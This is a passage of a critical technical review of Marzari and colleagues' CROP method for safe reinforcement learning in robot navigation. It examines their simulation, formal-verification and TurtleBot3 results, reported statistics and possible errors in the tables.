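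It's less clear how the unsafe regions enter this calculation. In the paper, d_safe is the larger of a fixed threshold and the squared distance from the robot to the centre of an unsafe region. Taken literally, this formula requires more clearance the farther the robot is from the region. At 2 metres away, the robot would have to stay 4 metres from any obstacle, so the program presumably does something else.

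Marzari and colleagues tested each policy with and without the whole layer, but not with a layer that used only the fixed threshold. So simply keeping a distance from detected obstacles may have produced most of the benefit.

They tested the layer on a simulated boat that monitors water quality, with drift, sensor noise and other disturbances. Marzari and colleagues report these results:

| Training method | Success without layer | Success with layer | Collisions without layer | Collisions with layer |
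|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 84.2% | 87.0% | 11.22% | 0.0% |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 89.7% | 96.7% | 0.007% | 0.0% |
| LPPO | 84.0% | 94.0% | 0.001% | 0.0% |

Plain PPO received no signal about collisions during training, so its 11.22% is the easiest figure to improve. The other two policies hardly collided even without the layer. They gained mainly in success, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to the layer freeing stuck boats. The evaluation used 100 trajectories, so 0.007% and 0.001% can't be shares of those trajectories. They may be percentages of individual steps, or fractions mistakenly given a percent sign.

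On a real TurtleBot3, the layer reduced LPPO's collision rate from 24.9% to 0.0% and raised its success rate from 72.7% to 100%. These are averages over ten trajectories with the three best policies. Even if each policy drove ten trajectories, zero collisions in 30 runs would be consistent with a true collision rate of almost 10%.

The layer also protects the robot only if the sensors detect the obstacle and the equations correctly describe how the robot moves. Marchesini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that barrier functions need an accurate model of the system, which CROP does not require. The calculation above also treats the obstacle as stationary, but a cylinder moving towards the robot reduces h even if the robot stands still. Marzari and colleagues used static obstacles in their indoor tests and left dynamic environments to future work.

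## Results in simulation, under formal verification and on a real robot

Marzari and colleagues tested CROP in two arenas that they built in Unity, a game engine. One arena had fixed, box-shaped obstacles. In the other, cylinders moved to random positions at a constant speed. The robot was the one with 21 lidar beams and six actions, and its policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units. They compared four methods, with ten training runs each:

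- PPO_CROP, with a merging threshold β of 0.1 and m = 10,000 sampled points per property
- PPO_violation, with five hand-written properties from earlier work and a few more for the robot's back
- PPO_cost, with a fixed penalty for each collision
- LPPO, with a limit on total cost of 5 for fixed obstacles and 12 for moving ones

LPPO's cost limits were the average costs of the penalty methods. It was therefore trained to match their collisions, with no incentive to go lower, so its success rate is more informative than its cost.

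Marzari and colleagues extended these experiments in their 2025 journal article, and Marzari gives the numbers in his thesis. He adds two baselines that also penalise collisions. RCPO (Reward Constrained Policy Optimization) weights the penalty with a Lagrangian multiplier, and P3O (Penalized PPO) scales it by the gap between the estimated cost and the limit. The robot in the thesis has 22 beams instead of 21.

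### Training with fixed and moving obstacles

In the fixed arena, Marzari and colleagues first compared how many properties were used to calculate each penalty. PPO_CROP used far more than PPO_violation, and the number rose towards the end of training, while PPO_violation's stayed constant. They conclude that CROP finds borderline situations that a designer would struggle to anticipate. Their calculation of avoided collisions uses 200,000 sampled points. At 10,000 points per property, that implies about 20 properties, compared with the five hand-written ones.

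Twenty properties is more than the method should produce. The penalty should use only properties that contain the observation before the crash, and CROP should normally have merged any of those that forbid the same action, leaving about one for each of the six actions. Perhaps the program sampled from the whole buffer or merged less than the rule requires.

PPO_CROP reached the most targets in the fixed arena, with the fewest collisions and the lowest violation. With moving obstacles, its violation was again the lowest, and its results for success and collisions were better than or similar to those of the other methods. LPPO stayed within its limits but reached the fewest targets in both arenas. The table shows how many percentage points lower PPO_CROP's violation was than the other methods' at the end of training.

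| Rival | Fixed, 2023 | Fixed, thesis | Moving, 2023 | Moving, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO_violation | 0.09 | – | 5.60 | – |
| PPO_cost | 5.87 | 4.5 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| LPPO | – | 1.3 | – | 1.9 |
| RCPO | – | 2.4 | – | 0.9 |
| P3O | – | 3.6 | – | 0.3 |

The thesis confirms that PPO_CROP ended training with the lowest violation, although P3O came close when obstacles moved. It also confirms that LPPO navigated poorly. RCPO and P3O did too with fixed obstacles, where all three kept their cost under the limit but reached fewer targets.

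With fixed obstacles, the hand-written properties did practically as well in 2023 as the collected ones, with a difference of only 0.09 points. CROP had a clearer advantage in Marzari's later experiment in the fixed arena. He trained one set of robots with CROP, one with 15 hand-written properties, and one with those 15 plus a new property after each collision, as in the companion paper. CROP had the highest success and ended with the fewest collisions. This is the best evidence that CROP's properties are more useful than a hand-written list. We can't tell from it how much the merging contributes, because CROP also dropped the hand-written properties.

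Violation is a favourable measure for PPO_CROP because the method's penalty trains the policy to reduce it. In the thesis, Marzari also computed each method's violation on properties from that method's own collisions, so the test varied with where each robot crashed.

The methods differ less in collisions than in violation. Marzari writes that PPO_CROP significantly reduced the cost in the fixed arena, but also that all methods had a similar average cost at convergence while their violation differed. He concludes that cost carries too little information to judge how safe a policy is. Another explanation for the similar costs is that the lower violation prevented few collisions.

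Marzari and colleagues also ran PPO_CROP, PPO_cost and LPPO on three standard benchmarks outside navigation, in which the agent controls a ball, a car or the running robot HalfCheetah. Over ten runs each, PPO_CROP had the best balance of reward, cost and violation. LPPO did about as well as PPO_cost and had trouble staying within its limit in some tasks.

### The "fewer collisions" figures

Marzari and colleagues convert the differences in violation into numbers of avoided collisions, such as 11,740 fewer than PPO_cost with fixed obstacles, which they get by multiplying 5.87% by 200,000 sampled points. The 11,740 are unsafe choices on sampled observations, not collisions by a moving robot.

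Marchesini and colleagues make the same conversion in the companion paper but accurately call the result "unsafe policy decisions". The thesis uses the term "collisions" again.

| Work | Difference in violation (points) | Sampled points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP paper, fixed obstacles | 0.09 and 5.87 | 200,000 | 180 and 11,740 fewer collisions |
| CROP paper, moving obstacles | 5.60 and 2.00 | 200,000 | 11,200 and 4,000 fewer collisions |
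| Companion paper | 2.2 and 4.6 | 60,000 | 1,320 and 2,760 fewer unsafe policy decisions |
| Thesis, against PPO_cost | 4.5 and 2.0 | 30,000 | 1,350 and 600 fewer collisions |

The calculated reduction in collisions depends on how many points the program samples. With moving obstacles, PPO_CROP leads PPO_cost by 2 percentage points in both the CROP paper and the thesis, but this amounts to 4,000 fewer collisions in the paper and 600 in the thesis. Both numbers are far larger than the measured cost, which averaged 5 and 12 for the penalty methods in the two arenas.

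### A new arena

Marzari and colleagues tested the policies in an arena not used for training, to see whether they could cope with unfamiliar surroundings. The arena measures 6 by 6 metres instead of 4 by 4 and contains fixed and moving obstacles of various shapes. Success is the number of targets reached.

| | PPO_CROP | PPO_cost | PPO_violation | LPPO | RCPO (thesis) | P3O (thesis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
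| Success | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 6.3 ± 1.5 |
| Cost | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 84.9 ± 28.6 | 2.1 ± 1.6 | 2.1 ± 1.9 | 2.3 ± 0.2 |
| Violation | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 79.7 ± 30.7 | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 2.0 ± 1.5 | 1.9 ± 0.7 |

The thesis repeats the 2023 figures for PPO_CROP, PPO_cost and LPPO unchanged, so it adds two rivals but no second measurement of CROP.

PPO_CROP has the best average on every measure. It reaches more than twice as many targets as LPPO at about the same cost. Its lead over PPO_cost is much less certain, because the reported ranges overlap on all three measures. If the ± values are standard deviations over ten runs, a Welch t-test, which compares two averages, gives p-values of about 0.5 for success, 0.09 for cost and 0.005 for violation. In that case, only the difference in violation is unlikely to be due to chance, and violation is what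 PPO_CROP was trained to reduce. The test doesn't show that PPO_CROP collides less than PPO with a plain collision penalty.

PPO_violation's cost of 84.9 is about 47 times PPO_CROP's. Marzari and colleagues don't discuss this result. They write only that PPO_CROP is safer than LPPO and PPO_cost, and the thesis omits PPO_violation from the table.

Marchesini and colleagues got a very different result in a similar test. Their robot had 11 beams, and their version of PPO_violation added one generated property per collision to the hand-written ones. PPO_violation had the lowest cost of the four methods, at 17.9, compared with 18.2 for LPPO, 25.5 for PPO_cost and 52.0 for plain PPO, which had no safety signal. In the CROP experiments, the costs of LPPO and PPO_cost were roughly a tenth of these values, while PPO_violation's was almost five times as high.

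The missing generated property may explain part of this. Without it, a crash outside every hand-written box isn't penalized, so a robot could learn to drive through some obstacles. If it stayed inside an obstacle for many steps, the cost would add up quickly. But in that case PPO_violation should also have done badly in the fixed training arena, where its violation was within 0.09 points of PPO_CROP's. A faulty run or a mistake in the table could also explain it. Until someone explains the 84.9, it's weak evidence that collected properties are better than hand-written ones.

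### Formal verification of the trained policies

Sampling can miss unsafe inputs, so Marzari and colleagues also ran formal verification on the finished policies. They used five hand-written properties, each forbidding one movement towards a nearby obstacle. PPO_violation had trained on properties like these and PPO_CROP had not, so the choice of test doesn't favour CROP. In each cell, the first number is for moving obstacles and the second for fixed ones.

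| Forbidden action | PPO_CROP | PPO_violation | LPPO | PPO_cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.09 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.30 |
| Turn right on the spot | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| Turn left on the spot | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.63 |
| Turn right while moving | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.57 |
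| Turn left while moving | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Sum | 1.66 / 1.74 | 1.83 / 1.89 | 2.03 / 2.22 | 2.17 / 2.58 |

PPO_CROP has the lowest sum in both arenas. It does best on the three properties that forbid driving towards an obstacle, but PPO_violation does better on the two that forbid turning on the spot. This fits the way CROP collects properties. A robot that turns on the spot gets no closer to a fixed obstacle, so it seldom crashes that way and CROP has little to learn from, whereas the hand-written rule forbids the turn anyway.

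CROP's lead over PPO_violation is small compared with the variation between runs. If the five properties are treated as independent, it is about 1.4 standard errors with moving obstacles and 0.9 with fixed ones. The lead over PPO_cost is about five standard errors in both arenas. This second comparison is the strongest 2023 evidence that CROP improves on a plain collision penalty, because it uses the same properties for every method.

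These numbers are more likely fractions than percentages, although the caption calls them percentages. A value of 0.45 would then mean that the policy picks the forbidden turn in 45% of the box, rather than 0.45%. Marchesini and colleagues list similar values without a percent sign, including 0.25, 0.49 and 0.5 for plain PPO with fixed obstacles. In the same paper, policies saved at random moments during training violate the same three properties in 74% to 81% of the box. If the values were percentages, plain PPO would have cut its violation more than a hundredfold without any signal about collisions. The ranking is the same either way, but if the values are fractions, the trained policies still break these rules very often.

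Marzari and colleagues write that formal verification guarantees that a trained model respects the properties, but it can do that only when the violation is zero, as Corsi and colleagues state. Every average in the table is above zero, so for each property at least one run of each method produced a policy that breaks it. The exact size of the violation is still useful for comparing policies.

Even for comparing methods, the sum has limited use. PPO_violation has the second-lowest sum in both training arenas but by far the most collisions in the new arena. Unless the 84.9 is a mistake, this contradicts the CROP paper's claim that a lower violation "directly maps into a lower cost".

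Marzari repeated the verification for his thesis with three properties, smaller boxes and the best policy from each method. The table gives the average violation, this time clearly in percent.

| Arena | PPO_CROP | LPPO | P3O | RCPO | PPO_cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles | 1.01% | 1.08% | 1.1% | 1.14% | 2.93% |
| Moving obstacles | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.1% |

PPO_CROP again has the lowest average, but with fixed obstacles only PPO_cost is far behind. Turning right remains PPO_CROP's weak point in that arena, at 1.81% against 0.5% for LPPO, 0.67% for P3O and 0.82% for RCPO. Marzari found that LPPO stands still in these situations, which avoids a collision but doesn't bring the robot to its target.

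The new test is also less independent of CROP than the old one, because Marzari chose the smaller boxes using information from the properties that CROP had collected. He also verified only one policy per method, so the results don't show the variation between runs.

### On the TurtleBot3

Unity can connect to the Robot Operating System (ROS), the software that runs the TurtleBot3, so Marzari and colleagues could transfer their policies from the simulator to a real robot. They compared PPO_CROP with PPO_violation in several difficult scenes and published a video. They don't report the number of trials or the success or collision rates for this comparison.

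For the later test, Marzari replaced PPO_violation with LPPO, which he considered the safest method after PPO_CROP. When the view ahead was clear, the LPPO robot tended to take the shorter path to the target and often hit the corners of obstacles. The PPO_CROP robot took a longer path around them. This observation is more specific than those in the 2023 paper, but it also rests on a video without trial counts.

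The videos show that a policy trained among obstacles it could drive through can avoid solid ones, at least in the scenes that Marzari and colleagues chose. The videos can't show how often the policy would fail. Neither test included PPO_cost, whose success came closest to PPO_CROP's in the new simulated arena.
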